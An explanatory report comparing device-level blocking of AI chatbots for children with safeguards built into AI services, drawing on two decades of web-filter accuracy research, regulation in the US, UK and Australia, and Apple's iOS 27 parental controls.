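# Blocking AI on children's devices or building safeguards into the model, judged by two decades of web filtering research

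## Controls on the device and controls in the model

Controls meant to protect children from harm by an AI service can sit on the child's device or in the service itself. A parent or school can set the device so that the service does not open. This is an endpoint block, since engineers call a person's phone, tablet or laptop an endpoint. The company that offers the service can make it safer by training the AI model to refuse certain requests, running other software that checks each message, or giving teenagers stricter settings than adults get. These are all model-side safeguards.

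Blocking is a much older practice than building safeguards into the model. Some American public libraries had web filters before 2000, and researchers have tested such filters for more than two decades. Safeguards for children inside AI products are a few years old at most, and some were added under pressure from lawsuits. *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a legislative hearing, counts at least 11 suits alleging psychological harm from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Character.AI runs companion chatbots, which can sustain a social relationship with the user. According to the same paper, the company barred minors from open-ended chat only after the suicide of a 14-year-old and the litigation that followed.

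### One request, from the tablet to the model and back

Suppose a 13-year-old opens a chatbot app on a tablet and asks for help with an essay on the *Odyssey*.

The earliest control is in the app store, because an app has to be installed on a tablet before a child can use it. A store can show an age rating, refuse a download to a child's account, or hold the download until a parent approves it.

Through the tablet's operating system, a parent who has set up a child account can block the app, limit its hours or block the same service in the browser. The operating system can also send the app an age signal, which gives the user's age range. Under AB 1043, a law California enacted in 2025, operating systems and app stores are to send this signal without identifying the child. The law treats a developer who receives it as knowing the user's age.

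Once the app opens, the tablet looks up the name of the operator's server in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and gets back a numerical address. A school, mobile carrier or broadband company can run a network filter that withholds the address or drops the traffic. Barnes, Cooper and colleagues (2016) wrote *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks after the internet's overall design. They list eight ways to stop a single web request: three on the machines at either end, four in the network between them and one in the directory.

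Encryption limits what a network filter can do. The company carrying a child's question to a chatbot can see the address it is going to, its size and when it was sent, but not the words. To read the words, the filter has to impersonate the chatbot's server, using a certificate that the child's tablet is set to trust. Some organisations do this on devices they manage, but Barnes and colleagues point out that whoever runs the filter could then also read a user's banking or health pages. A network filter that can't read the words mostly has to allow or block an entire AI service.

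The question now reaches the operator, which must first work out whether a child sent it. The operator may rely on the age the user typed in, a formal check, or age prediction, which estimates age from how the account is used. It may run the question through a classifier, a program that scores text for danger, before the model receives it. The model's training then shapes whether its reply helps, declines or points the child to a crisis line. The operator can check the reply as well. The reply returns over the same network, still encrypted, and appears on the tablet, where a monitoring product may scan it and alert a parent. Unlike filtering, monitoring reports what happened and leaves the content in place.

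Australia has written most of this route into regulation. Industry associations drafted nine codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online-safety regulator, registered them (eSafety Commissioner, *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes*, 2025). The codes took effect between December 2025 and March 2026, with some age checks following later in 2026.

| Control point | Who holds it | Main duty under the Australian codes |
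|---|---|---|
| Device | Operating system provider | Offer child accounts with safety tools, and keep improving the tools |
| App store | Store owner | Check age before a user downloads an app rated 18+ |
| Network | Internet provider | Tell customers about filtering products and deal with compatibility problems |
| AI service and its model | Operator | Where the risk to children is high, check age; where it is lower, either check age or prevent the service from generating age-restricted material |

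The internet provider only has to provide information and does not have to filter. The codes also deal mainly with age-restricted material such as pornography, self-harm content and serious violence. A chatbot that made a child dependent on it without producing such material would seem to fall largely outside them.

Barnes and colleagues concluded that filtering should happen on the user's device whenever possible, because software there can potentially see the whole exchange, block narrowly and leave other people's traffic alone. They noted that this depends on the user's cooperation, since someone who does not want the block can disable it or use another device. In a family, the parent may want the block while the 13-year-old using the tablet does not. Barnes and colleagues also wrote that the best way to block a service is to disable it at the server, which the operator controls.

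Device controls also need someone to set them up. The California State Assembly cited a 2025 survey in which 47% of parents used screen-time controls on smartphones. Fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using those apps' monitoring tools. An operator can switch on a safeguard for every account it believes belongs to a child, without a parent having to do anything.

### How a filter sorts the web

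Most school filters start from a list of categories. The filter company sorts websites into them, and the customer picks which ones to block. The US Supreme Court described a library version in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), in which staff could block "Pornography" or "Violence", exempt "Education", "History" and "Medical", and add or remove single sites by hand. The method has changed little. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn*, a newsroom investigation that drew on filter records from 16 American school districts, found that districts often choose categories without fully knowing what each one covers, because the companies treat their lists as trade secrets. Labels can also mislead. In Securly, one of the most popular school filters, the "sexual content" category covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy sites and is not meant to contain pornography.

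Keyword rules are cruder because they block any web address, search or page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. A rule against "breast" will block a page on cancer screening.

Newer products analyse the page itself. A program trained on labelled examples scores text and images when a child requests them, which helps with pages that no list yet includes. Vendors now market this as the answer to AI, and Smoothwall, a filter company, argues in *Safeguarding in the Age of AI* that only real-time filters can adequately handle generative AI. Smoothwall has a commercial interest in that claim, but SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, has also warned schools that traditional filtering may no longer be enough and that some providers may not offer real-time analysis. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), British guidance for schools, states that no filtering system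 can be 100% effective.

A filter can fail in two directions.

| | The filter blocks the page | The filter lets the page through |
|---|---|---|
| **A page it was meant to stop** | Correct block: a listed pornography site | Underblocking: a new pornography site that is not yet on the list |
| **A page it was meant to allow** | Overblocking: a cancer-screening page that trips a keyword rule | Correct pass: an encyclopedia entry on the *Odyssey* |

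Whether a filter overblocks depends on whose intention it is judged by. The Rockwood district in Missouri blocked The Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention service for LGBTQ+ young people, for its middle schoolers. The district's filter has a "human sexuality" category for such sites, and the district's policy was to block first and unblock only for a compelling reason. From the district's point of view the filter worked, but a 12-year-old looking for help would see it differently. In 2003 the Supreme Court plurality used the intention of the filter's customer as the standard, defining overblocking as the mistaken blocking of lawful speech outside the categories that the software's users meant to block. By that definition, a very strict policy carried out perfectly has no overblocking, so anyone reading a test of a filter needs to know whose intention the testers used.

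The two error rates also have different denominators. The underblocking rate is the share of harmful pages that get through, and the overblocking rate is the share of acceptable pages that the filter stops. In a hypothetical example, pupils request 10,000 pages, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter misses 10% of the harmful pages and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It stops 90 harmful pages and 198 acceptable ones, so more than two thirds of the blocks are mistakes even though both error rates look reasonable. Because harmful pages are rare in ordinary schoolwork, even a small overblocking rate produces many mistaken blocks.

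### Judging a service and judging a conversation

Both errors have counterparts in an AI model. It may give a child an answer it should have withheld, or refuse a request it should have met (an over-refusal). The resemblance to web filtering weakens after that, because the model's answer doesn't exist until the child asks for it.

A web page exists before a child opens it, so a filter company can visit it, label it and correct the label later. Two children who open the page on the same day will usually see much the same thing, and a tester can fetch it again to check the filter's work. But an AI service composes its answer after the question arrives, and the answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation. The same web address can provide help with the *Odyssey* in the afternoon and sexual role-play at night. A list of addresses cannot distinguish those two conversations, because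 neither existed when the company compiled the list.

An endpoint block or a category list applies to the whole service, so it stops both role-play and essay help or neither. A safeguard in the model can, at least in principle, block one and allow the other, because it works on the words as they come and the operator also has the earlier messages. Years before chatbots were common, Barnes and colleagues made the related observation that an application that does its own blocking can often make finer distinctions than general-purpose software on the same device.

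The distinction between device and model controls is somewhat less clear for filters that work in real time. A filter that runs on the tablet or can decrypt the traffic can score a chatbot's reply as it appears. England's Department for Education now includes AI-generated content in its definition of what school filtering covers, according to Smoothwall's *The 2026 DfE Filtering and Monitoring Standards*. A real-time filter still works from outside the model, though, and may have only the latest few lines to assess.

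Blocks have some advantages over safeguards. A block works whether or not the parent trusts the operator, and it works on services that have no safeguards. A safeguard protects the child only inside one company's product. But search engines now return AI-generated results, and messaging and social apps can contain chatbots, so a parent who blocks every stand-alone chatbot may still miss some AI. The draft Australian rules on companion chatbots had a similar gap. During negotiations, the eSafety Commissioner objected that they did not extend to chatbots inside messaging and social media services, and the final codes cover them.

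### Why American schools filter

American schools filter the web because federal money depends on it. Congress passed the *Children's Internet Protection Act* (CIPA) in 2000. To get discounted internet access through E-rate, a federal subsidy programme, a school or library must certify that it enforces an internet safety policy and runs a "technology protection measure", in practice a filter. *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, a consumer guide from the federal communications regulator, the FCC, adds that the institution must first give public notice and hold at least one hearing or meeting. Schools must also monitor minors' online activity and teach appropriate online behaviour, but the Act does not require them to track identifiable users.

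The filter only has to block pictures that are obscene or that are child pornography and, on computers used by minors (anyone under 17), pictures that are "harmful to minors". Legally, a picture is harmful to minors if it appeals to a prurient interest, shows sexual matter in a way that is patently offensive for minors, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them.

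CIPA's filtering rule does not cover a chatbot's text, however sexual or dangerous, though an image generator's output could qualify. USAC's *CIPA*, guidance from the body that administers E-rate, states that the wider safety policy must address minors' access to inappropriate matter and their safety in chat rooms and other direct electronic communication. It leaves the school board or another local authority to decide what is inappropriate. The Act also expressly allows schools to block more than it requires. A district that blocks a text chatbot is therefore making its own decision, even if its block screen cites CIPA. As The Markup noted, the financial incentive favors more filtering, because the government can refuse subsidies to a district that fails to filter pornography, while the law sets no penalty for filtering too much.

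Libraries, patrons and website publishers challenged the Act, and a three-judge federal court struck down its library provisions after a trial. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment on June 23, 2003, by six votes to three, without a majority opinion. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to choosing books. He reasoned that libraries had always left pornography off their shelves and that, since nobody can review the web item by item, excluding whole categories was a reasonable substitute. He accepted that filters make mistakes, but answered that a patron "need only ask a librarian" to unblock a site or, if an adult, to turn the filter off.

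The two justices who supplied the fifth and sixth votes relied on the same remedy, which was that adults could ask a librarian to unblock material. Justice Kennedy thought the case against the law was weak if librarians did this without significant delay, and he left room for a new challenge if they did not. Justice Breyer applied a stricter test than Rehnquist but still upheld the law, partly because asking a librarian was a comparatively small burden.

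The Court, then, approved a filter whose mistakes someone on site could correct. Many pupils have no such person. Of the 16 districts in The Markup's investigation, ten gave students no way to appeal a blocked site, and three more took requests only through teachers. Unblocking also works poorly for AI, because a librarian can unblock a single wrongly blocked page, but unblocking a chatbot allows every conversation it can produce.

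### What to ask of either control

Someone choosing between a block and a safeguard, or paying for both, can put the same four questions to each.

A block misses AI services that aren't on its list and AI features inside permitted apps, while a safeguard may let harmful answers through, perhaps only late in a long conversation. Children can also circumvent controls by using technical tricks, borrowing a sibling's phone or giving a false age. Some children will move to another service with weaker protection, which is known as displacement.

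A log of blocked requests cannot show whether a control reduces harm, because it does not record what the child did next or whether the request would have hurt anyone. Controls also prevent some lawful use, most visibly through overblocking and over-refusal. There is also a chilling effect when children who expect a block, or a report to a parent, stop asking questions they had every right to ask, and those unasked questions do not appear in any records.

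## Testing what a filter misses and what it wrongly blocks

To measure a filter's accuracy, a tester needs a set of web pages, a judgement on which of them the filter should block, and fixed filter settings. The tester requests every page through the filter and counts the pages it wrongly allows (underblocking) and the pages it wrongly blocks (overblocking). Both counts are necessary because a filter that blocked the entire web would have no underblocking.

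A filter's test results depend heavily on where the test pages come from. Search results resemble what a child sees when looking something up. A random sample of the web is less biased, but it contains so little pornography that reviewers may have to check thousands of pages to find a hundred examples. Lists of popular sites reflect what people visit, but they often contain only home pages.

Someone then has to label the pages. Human raters are slow and disagree about borderline cases such as sex education. Using a filter company's labels is cheaper, but then the test partly measures whether two companies agree. The tester also has to choose which settings to test, because a product with three levels of strictness is in effect three filters.

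### Health pages and pornography in 2002

The clearest evidence on filter settings comes from *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, a study published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2002. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues simulated teenagers' web searches, covering 24 health topics and running six searches for pornography. Of the 3,987 results, they classified 2,467 as health information, 516 as pornography and the rest as neither. They then tested seven filters, each at two or three levels of strictness. Six of the filters were common in schools and libraries, and one was made for home computers.

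The first two columns of figures below are their averages. The other three apply those averages to an assumed mix of 10 pornographic pages and 990 health pages.

| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages stopped, of 10 | Health pages stopped, of 990 | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 87% | 1.4% | 8.7 | 14 | 61% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% | 9.0 | 50 | 85% |
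| Strictest | 91% | 24% | 9.1 | 238 | 96% |

Moving a filter from its loosest setting to its strictest blocks 0.4 more pornographic pages and about 224 more health pages. The choice of product mattered much less. At the loosest setting, the best filter blocked 0.6% of health pages and the worst blocked 2.3%.

The filters blocked pages about sexual health far more often than health pages in general. They blocked 9% of them at the loosest setting and 50% at the strictest, according to *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites*, an Associated Press report on the study carried by Government Technology. At the intermediate setting, they blocked 27% of pages about condoms. The strictest settings blocked a federal guide to birth control and a fact page on genital herpes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002)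 reported that even the loosest setting blocked about one in ten of the non-pornographic results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay".

The Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF), a health-policy charity, paid for the study. KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concluded that filters could block pornography without much damage to health research if schools and libraries avoided the strictest settings. But in an accompanying poll, only one in 20 of the school districts and library systems that used filters had chosen the loosest setting, which produced the 1.4% figure, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*.

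The comparison is a little unfair to the strict settings. Their makers also designed them to block hate speech, violence and gambling, but the study counted only blocked pornography as a benefit. A school that wanted all of this material blocked would have gained something the table leaves out, though it would still have lost half of the sexual health pages.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even at the loosest setting, most of the blocks in the table are wrong because, as in the earlier example of pupils' requests, harmless items far outnumber harmful ones. The table is based on an assumed 99 health pages for every pornographic one.

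Let *p* be the share of requested pages that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful pages that the filter blocks, and *w* the overblocking rate, or the share of harmless pages that it blocks. On average, the filter makes *p* × *d* correct blocks and (1 − *p*) × *w* wrong ones per page requested. Most blocks are wrong when *w*/*d* is larger than *p*/(1 − *p*). If 1% of requested pages are harmful and the filter blocks 87% of them, most blocks are wrong once the overblocking rate passes about 0.9%.

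If half of the 1,000 pages were pornographic instead, the same filter at the same setting would make 435 correct blocks and seven wrong ones, with the same error rates as before. A tester who fills the sample with pornography can therefore report accurate error rates and still give a misleading idea of how often a block at home will be a mistake.

British data show the effect in filters that households used. Rowe and King (2015), in *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters*, analysed about 6.3 million test requests that the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, had sent through ordinary broadband and mobile connections. They used each provider's description of its filter to work out what it should block, and took each site's category from DMOZ, a volunteer-edited web directory.

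Rowe and King scored eight filters, which wrongly blocked only 0.2% to 0.6% of acceptable pages. (They give 2% to 6% in their summary, but only the lower figures fit the rest of their results.) Because few of the pages tested should have been blocked, even this low rate meant that 52% to 92% of the blocks were wrong, depending on the filter. The filters also missed 30% to 82% of the pages they should have blocked. TalkTalk's filter had the smallest share of wrong blocks and missed the most.

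Those shares of wrong blocks may be somewhat too high, because DMOZ gave each site a single category and members of the public could submit sites they already suspected a filter of blocking. But some of the mistakes are hard to dispute. For example, BT's filter, which covered tobacco, blocked a site that helps gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people stop smoking.

EFF, an American digital-rights group, tested the blocking software that schools used and counted at least one wrong block for every correct one (EFF, 2003). EFF and the Open Rights Group both had reasons to look for overblocking. A statistician working for the US government found similar or worse ratios, although the government also stood to gain if filters looked bad.

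### The same filters on three samples

Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, tested web filters for the Justice Department while it was defending the Child Online Protection Act of 1998 (COPA). The act required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Opponents argued that filters would protect children with less damage to free speech, so the department wanted to know how well filters worked.

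In *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, Stark describes drawing random pages from the search indexes of Google and MSN. He also sampled real searches from about 1.3 billion that the government had subpoenaed from AOL, MSN and Yahoo, added the 685 most popular searches from a commercial tracking service, and took the first ten results of each. A team at the consultancy CRA International opened and labelled the pages. Of the 63,105 that worked, 1,382 were adult entertainment. The team then ran the filters in 15 configurations, three of which appear here.

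| | Random pages from search indexes | Results of ordinary searches | Results of the most popular searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult pages in the sample | 1.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| AOL Mature Teen | Missed 8.6–8.9%, wrongly blocked 22.6–23.6% | Missed 6.2%, wrongly blocked 12.5% | Missed 1.3%, wrongly blocked 19.6% |
| SafeEyes | Missed 15.2–16.2%, wrongly blocked 3.2–3.3% | Missed 13.7%, wrongly blocked 1.9% | Missed 2.0%, wrongly blocked 16.5% |
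| Norton, custom settings | Missed 54.2–58.4%, wrongly blocked 0.4–0.9% | Missed 43.4%, wrongly blocked 0.0% | Missed 10.2%, wrongly blocked 2.9% |

All three filters caught a much larger share of pornographic pages when the pages came from popular searches. Filter companies probably know those sites best. Norton missed more than half of the adult pages in the random samples but only a tenth of those in the results of the most popular searches.

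Whether overblocking is worse in popular searches depends on how it is measured. SafeEyes wrongly blocked about 3% of clean random pages but 16.5% of clean pages from popular searches, perhaps because harmless pages that turn up beside pornography look more like it. Yet its wrong blocks fell from about 3.5 for each correct block to about one, because popular searches returned much more pornography for it to block. For AOL Mature Teen, the strictest filter, Stark put the same ratio at 22 or 23 in the indexes, 7.6 in ordinary search results and 1.1 in popular ones.

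These figures could support very different conclusions, depending on the filter. The Sun Journal reported from the trial that the American Civil Liberties Union, which was challenging the law, cited Stark as proof that filters were more than 90% effective. AOL Mature Teen was that effective, but it also blocked nearly a quarter of the clean pages in the indexes. The least restrictive filter blocked only about 40% of the adult pages.

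Stark's samples were much better than those in the earlier tests that the law's opponents relied on. One of those tests used pages from a single explicit Google search, and another used no more than 30 pages. But random sampling turned up few adult pages, only about 110 of the 10,009 working pages from Google's index, so the underblocking rates for that index are rough. Stark also measured overblocking only on pages with no nudity and no reference to sex. This excludes sex education, which the JAMA study had found most likely to be wrongly blocked.

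### Government tests in Europe and Australia

The European Commission has paid for several rounds of parental-control testing. In the first, a three-year project, 140 parents and teachers helped assess 26 tools, and Collier (2009), in *Filtering improved*, reported that the tools had become better at blocking pornography. In a later round, though, all 26 products tested missed more than 20% of harmful content, according to iTnews' *Vista proven an effective net filter by EC tests*. Digital Trends' *EU to parents* reported that the tools worked well on ordinary adult sites but badly on social networks and blogs.

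The most detailed account covers SIP-BENCH III, which tested parental control tools in four rounds between 2013 and 2016. *Benchmarking of parental control tools for the online protection of children* (Vulcano, Angeletti and Croll, 2017) describes a test set of 4,000 items in six languages. A third was sexual material, and a third was other harmful content, including violence, racism, drugs, self-harm and gambling. The rest was harmless material chosen to resemble harmful content, such as sex education, the history of genocide and news about terrorism. The researchers stored copies on their own servers so that they could test every tool on the same pages, and they left each tool on its default settings.

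The researchers gave each tool a score from 0 to 4 that combined both kinds of error, where 0 was worse than guessing, 2 was fair and 3 was good. No tool scored above 2.5 in any round. For children aged 12 and under, the average score for tools on personal computers rose from about 1.3 in the first round to about 2.0 in the fourth, though the researchers also changed some of the tools. Filtering worked better on adult content than on other harmful material, and better in English than in other languages. Every tool failed additional checks on user-generated content, such as harmful comments added to a harmless page.

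A combined score hides whether a tool's mistakes are mostly missed content or wrongly blocked content. Vulcano and colleagues noted that tools with little overblocking tended to miss a great deal, and vice versa. Given two tools with the same score, a parent of a six-year-old and a parent of a 16-year-old might reasonably choose differently.

In 2008, Australia tested six filters in a laboratory because its government wanted internet providers to run them for everyone. *Closed environment testing of ISP-level internet content filtering* is the official report on the trial. The filters let through 2% to 13% of the material they should have blocked, according to *EFA says filtering trial a failure*, a statement by Electronic Frontiers Australia, which opposed the policy. Five of the six also slowed the connection by 21% to 86%, and the most accurate filters were often the slowest.

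A pilot with real providers followed. When the communications minister, Stephen Conroy, announced mandatory filtering in December 2009, he said the pilot had shown that providers could filter a defined list of addresses with 100% accuracy. Crikey's *Internet filters can block ACMA's blacklist so what* (2009) accepted this limited claim. A filter that matches addresses against a list ought to block everything on that list. The figure does not show whether the regulator had listed the right pages, or how much harmful material was missing from the list.

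Six providers in the pilot also tried the harder task of blocking wider categories, and reached 78% to 84% accuracy on a list of test pages, according to Computerworld's *Mandatory ISP level filtering report released*. The testing company described this as an improvement on its earlier results. Customers can't tell from such a figure how many harmless pages the filters blocked.

### The newest results

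The best filters now block nearly all pornography in laboratory tests. For *Parental Test 2026* (2026), the German testing institute AV-TEST ran Kaspersky Safe Kids in November and December 2025 against about 6,200 sites it was supposed to block and 1,220 age-appropriate ones, in six languages. The filter blocked 98.6% of adult sites on Windows and 96.6% on Android. Averaged over all categories, it blocked 92.5% on Windows and 86.2% on Android.

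The filter also blocked 8.7% of the age-appropriate sites on Windows and 7.9% on Android. AV-TEST calls these rates low, but if one site in a hundred should be blocked, the Windows filter would wrongly block about nine sites for every one it blocked correctly. The testers had switched on 13 of the product's 14 categories, including news, shopping and religion, so a parent who blocked only pornography might well see fewer mistakes.

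Another laboratory got a very different overblocking result for Kaspersky. AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Certification 2026* (2026) lists the company's product as one of two that passed in April 2026. To pass, a product had to block at least 95% of 1,000 adult pages and none of 200 child-safe ones. Pages made for children are about the easiest harmless pages to recognise, and the test used only 200. Even if these were a random sample of harmless pages, zero mistakes would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, wrong blocks would outnumber correct ones if 1% of pages were harmful.

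Certification can also make the market look better than it is. Four companies entered in 2026, and the laboratory publishes only the products that pass, according to AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Certification Test 2026* (2026). The pass mark was 98% in 2024, when only one product met it, and AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Certification Test 2024* (2024) announced that it would drop to 95% from the following year.

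Free filters do worse. AV-Comparatives' *DNS Test 2025* compared six free services that block a site by refusing to look up its address. The best blocked 92% of 1,000 adult sites, and the worst blocked 52%. None blocked any of the 200 child-friendly sites.

One of the six, dns0.eu, was also in a much larger test, and the results again depended heavily on the sample. In *To Block Or Not To Block?*, Liberato, Affinito and colleagues (2025) ran the million most popular web domains through eight filter configurations, using Cisco's category labels. The children's version of dns0.eu blocked 70.5% of adult domains, close to the 66% in the smaller test. But it also blocked 6.8% of education and research domains and 11.2% of those about government and law. The smaller test didn't include sites that weren't made for children, though a child doing homework will visit plenty of them.

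The million-domain test turned up other large differences:

| Configuration | Adult content blocked | News and media blocked | Fitness and medicine blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton Family | 74.5% | 12.7% | 15.6% |
| OpenDNS FamilyShield | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ASUS router | 63.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| TP-Link router, 31 keywords | 27.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Netgear router, Adult setting | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
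| Netgear router, Child setting | 5.0% | 28.2% | 13.4% |

Netgear's Child setting blocked less adult content than the same router's Adult setting, and it also blocked more than a quarter of news sites. This is a worse trade-off than the strict settings of 2002, which stopped slightly more pornography than looser ones. Parents who choose the strictest option cannot assume that it adds protection. The TP-Link router blocks only domain names containing words that the parent types in. The researchers used 31 words suggested by ChatGPT, which blocked far more adult sites than any of Netgear's settings.

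OpenDNS has the best figures in the table, but its owner, Cisco, supplied the labels and some of the funding. OpenDNS's near-perfect record on harmless sites may partly reflect being judged against its owner's labels. Cisco also had no category for 22% of the domains, mostly less popular ones, so the test cannot show whether the filters treated those correctly.

### What improved and what nobody measured

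Pornography blocking has probably improved, at least in the best paid products. Filters blocked about 90% of pornography on average in 2002, and Kaspersky blocked close to 99% on Windows in late 2025. The tests used different pages, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Other harmful material has been harder to filter. BetaNews' *Just how effective are parental control products?* (2014) reported that the built-in controls of Apple's iOS 7 blocked 92% of pornography in a test, but only 62% of unsuitable material overall. Kaspersky did much better in the 2025 test, blocking 89% of violent sites on Windows and 85% on Android.

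Overblocking shows little sign of similar progress. Kaspersky's overblocking rate of 8.7% with nearly everything switched on falls between the 2002 rates for health pages at the intermediate and strictest settings. Products also still vary enormously. *Technical Evaluation of Android Parental Control Tools and PDNS Filtering Services*, a Chilean study of 1,427 websites, likewise found inconsistent accuracy among services that block sites by refusing to look up their addresses.

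It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from machine learning. Liberato and colleagues left newer AI-based tools to future work. The two testing laboratories score each product as a whole, so their results do not separate pages that a company had already listed from pages that a trained program classified in real time. These tests therefore neither support nor refute Smoothwall's claim that only real-time filters can handle generative AI. A useful test would use new pages that aren't on any list and compare the same product with its real-time analysis on and off.

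Almost all of these error rates are for web pages or whole sites. Vulcano and colleagues included some videos and images in their test set, but for live conversation they recorded only whether a tool could block or monitor services such as Skype. AV-TEST did much the same with apps, marking application control as present on Windows, Android and iOS. Such feature lists show whether a parent can block an app, but not how often a tool misses harmful messages or stops harmless ones inside an app the parent allows. None of the 13 categories in AV-TEST's test was for AI services.

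## Setting up and testing an AI block on a device

A parent or school can block AI on a child's device in five ways: by app, by website, by category, by allowing only an approved list, or by switching off a built-in AI feature. The device checks something different in each case, so each type of block misses different AI.

### What the device checks

An app block depends on which app the child taps. The operating system has the app's name, its age rating and a record of whether a parent approved the download, but no information about what a chatbot inside the app will write. Approval before download can still work well. In *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, Redeker (2026) describes how her daughter, then about seven, saw an advertisement for an "AI friend" app while playing a marble game. The girl tapped download, the iPad sent Redeker an approval request, and she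 refused it. But the controls had not stopped the advertisement, because Redeker had already approved the game that showed it.

Blocking software in the browser has the full address of each page, so it can block one part of a site and leave the rest open. A filter that works through the domain name system has only the domain name. If a search engine serves AI answers from the same domain as its ordinary results, this kind of filter has to block both or neither.

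The list of addresses to block can be short. Starry Hope's *Chromebook Parental Controls for AI Chatbots* (2026), a consumer guide, gives nine addresses that cover eight well-known chatbots. It advises parents to review the list every few months because services change their names and copycat services appear. ChatGPT has changed its main address once.

With a category block, the filter company keeps the list of AI services and decides borderline cases, such as whether a search engine that writes its own answers counts as AI. The filter can't block a service the company hasn't classified yet, and some products have no AI category.

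An approved list blocks every website until a parent allows it, so the device will block a chatbot site that launched this morning even if nobody in the family has heard of it. Starry Hope warns that approving every homework site, video and source by hand for a teenager with real schoolwork soon becomes "a part-time job". Approval also applies to an address, whatever appears there later, so if an approved homework site adds its own chatbot next month, the old approval will probably cover it.

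Turning off an operating system's built-in AI features doesn't require a list of AI services to block, because the company that makes the system knows where it has put its own AI. For the same reason, the setting usually doesn't affect other companies' AI.

### Why AI is harder to list than pornography

A pornography site contains mostly pornography, so a filter company can block the whole domain and lose little else. AI is often one part of a product that the child needs for other reasons. Search engines, browsers, messaging apps and office software now include AI assistants. In June 2026, Apple (2026) announced new AI features in Photos, Safari, Messages and Mail. A parent is unlikely to block Messages to remove a writing assistant, since the child also uses the app to reach the family.

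Blocking a large AI company's website and app does not block small apps that resell its model. Such an app sends the child's message to its developer's server, which forwards it to the AI company and passes back the reply. The child's device connects only to the developer's server. Developers don't need to build any AI to make these apps, and they can produce them cheaply and release them under many names.

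New services appear before the filter company has listed them. The number missing from the list depends on how often services launch and how long the company takes to list each one. In an invented example, if 40 new chatbot apps and sites appeared every month and the company took six weeks on average to list each one, about 60 would be missing at any time. Listing them twice as fast would still leave about 30 missing.

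Some models also run on the device itself. Once the model is on a laptop or phone, a conversation with it creates no network traffic, so a site list or a school's network filter cannot block it. An app block or a feature switch can still work.

### How encryption moved filtering onto the device

When schools first installed filters, most web traffic was unencrypted. A machine on the school network could read the full address and text of every page, so the school could run keyword rules on that machine without changing anything on the pupils' computers.

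Most websites have since adopted encryption, so a network filter can usually read little more than the domain name, and newer protocols can hide that as well. To filter more finely, a school can decrypt the traffic on its network, which has the privacy drawbacks described earlier, or put the filter on the device, where the browser has already decrypted the page. A filter on the device also keeps working when a pupil takes the laptop home.

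The maker of a device's operating system decides what other companies' software may do on it. A browser extension can read a chatbot's replies on a web page but has no access to a separate chatbot app. On iPhones, according to the California State Assembly, other companies' monitoring apps cannot monitor mobile data, and they can scan iMessage and WhatsApp only through periodic backups to separate hardware. The Assembly took this mainly from vendors' and reviewers' pages, so the details may be out of date for some products. However, Apple's *Helping Protect Kids Online 2025* (2025) lists a software framework that lets other companies' apps offer parental controls on a child's device.

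### Apple's controls after iOS 27

Apple released new parental controls with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026. It had previewed them in June, while British and American regulators were tightening their deadlines (Constantin, 2026, *Apple previews its biggest parental controls update in years*).

Ask to Browse is the most useful change for blocking AI. When a child tries to open a new website, the device sends a request to a parent, who can look at the site before deciding. 9to5Mac's *Apple is giving Screen Time and parental controls a long overdue upgrade* (2026) reported that, during testing, the feature was on by default for children under 13 and optional for teenagers. It also applied to embedded content, so a YouTube video would not appear on an approved site if the parent hadn't allowed YouTube. A chatbot embedded from another company's site might be blocked in the same way, though Apple's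 example was video.

Ask to Browse works as an approved list that grows one request at a time, so it doesn't need a list of AI services to block. This makes it a good control for a nine-year-old. It doesn't protect a 15-year-old unless a parent turns it on, and the teenager may then send requests all evening.

Apple has no comparable setting for AI as a category. Apple's (2026) press release announcing the controls lists entertainment, games and social media as categories for daily time limits and doesn't mention chatbots. According to 9to5Mac, parents can create their own categories, so they could group the chatbot apps they know about and limit those.

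Several conditions have to hold before any of this works:

- The child must be signed in to a child account, which Apple requires under 13 and offers up to 18. A child using a hand-me-down device under someone else's account gets none of the protections, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple parental controls in iOS 27*, points out.
- The account needs the right birthday. Apple's *Child Safety* page warns that some safeguards may not switch on otherwise.
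- Every device in the family group must run the new software. One forgotten iPad or watch can hold up the new controls for the whole family.

The first condition will often not be met for younger children. The California State Assembly cited a survey in which 60% of parents said their child under 12 used a smartphone, most often the parent's own.

Reviewers have also reported gaps in the controls. Gadget Hacks' *How iOS 27 Screen Time Parental Controls Close One Gap, Miss Another*, written before the release and drawing partly on The Verge, reported that an app a parent had deleted could return without a new approval. It also raised the question of whether Ask to Browse would work outside Safari. In September, Pogorelec reported that Apple lists the feature for Safari and other browsers built on WebKit, Apple's browser software, which leaves some doubt about the browsers inside social media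 apps. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, notes complaints that app time limits don't always work.

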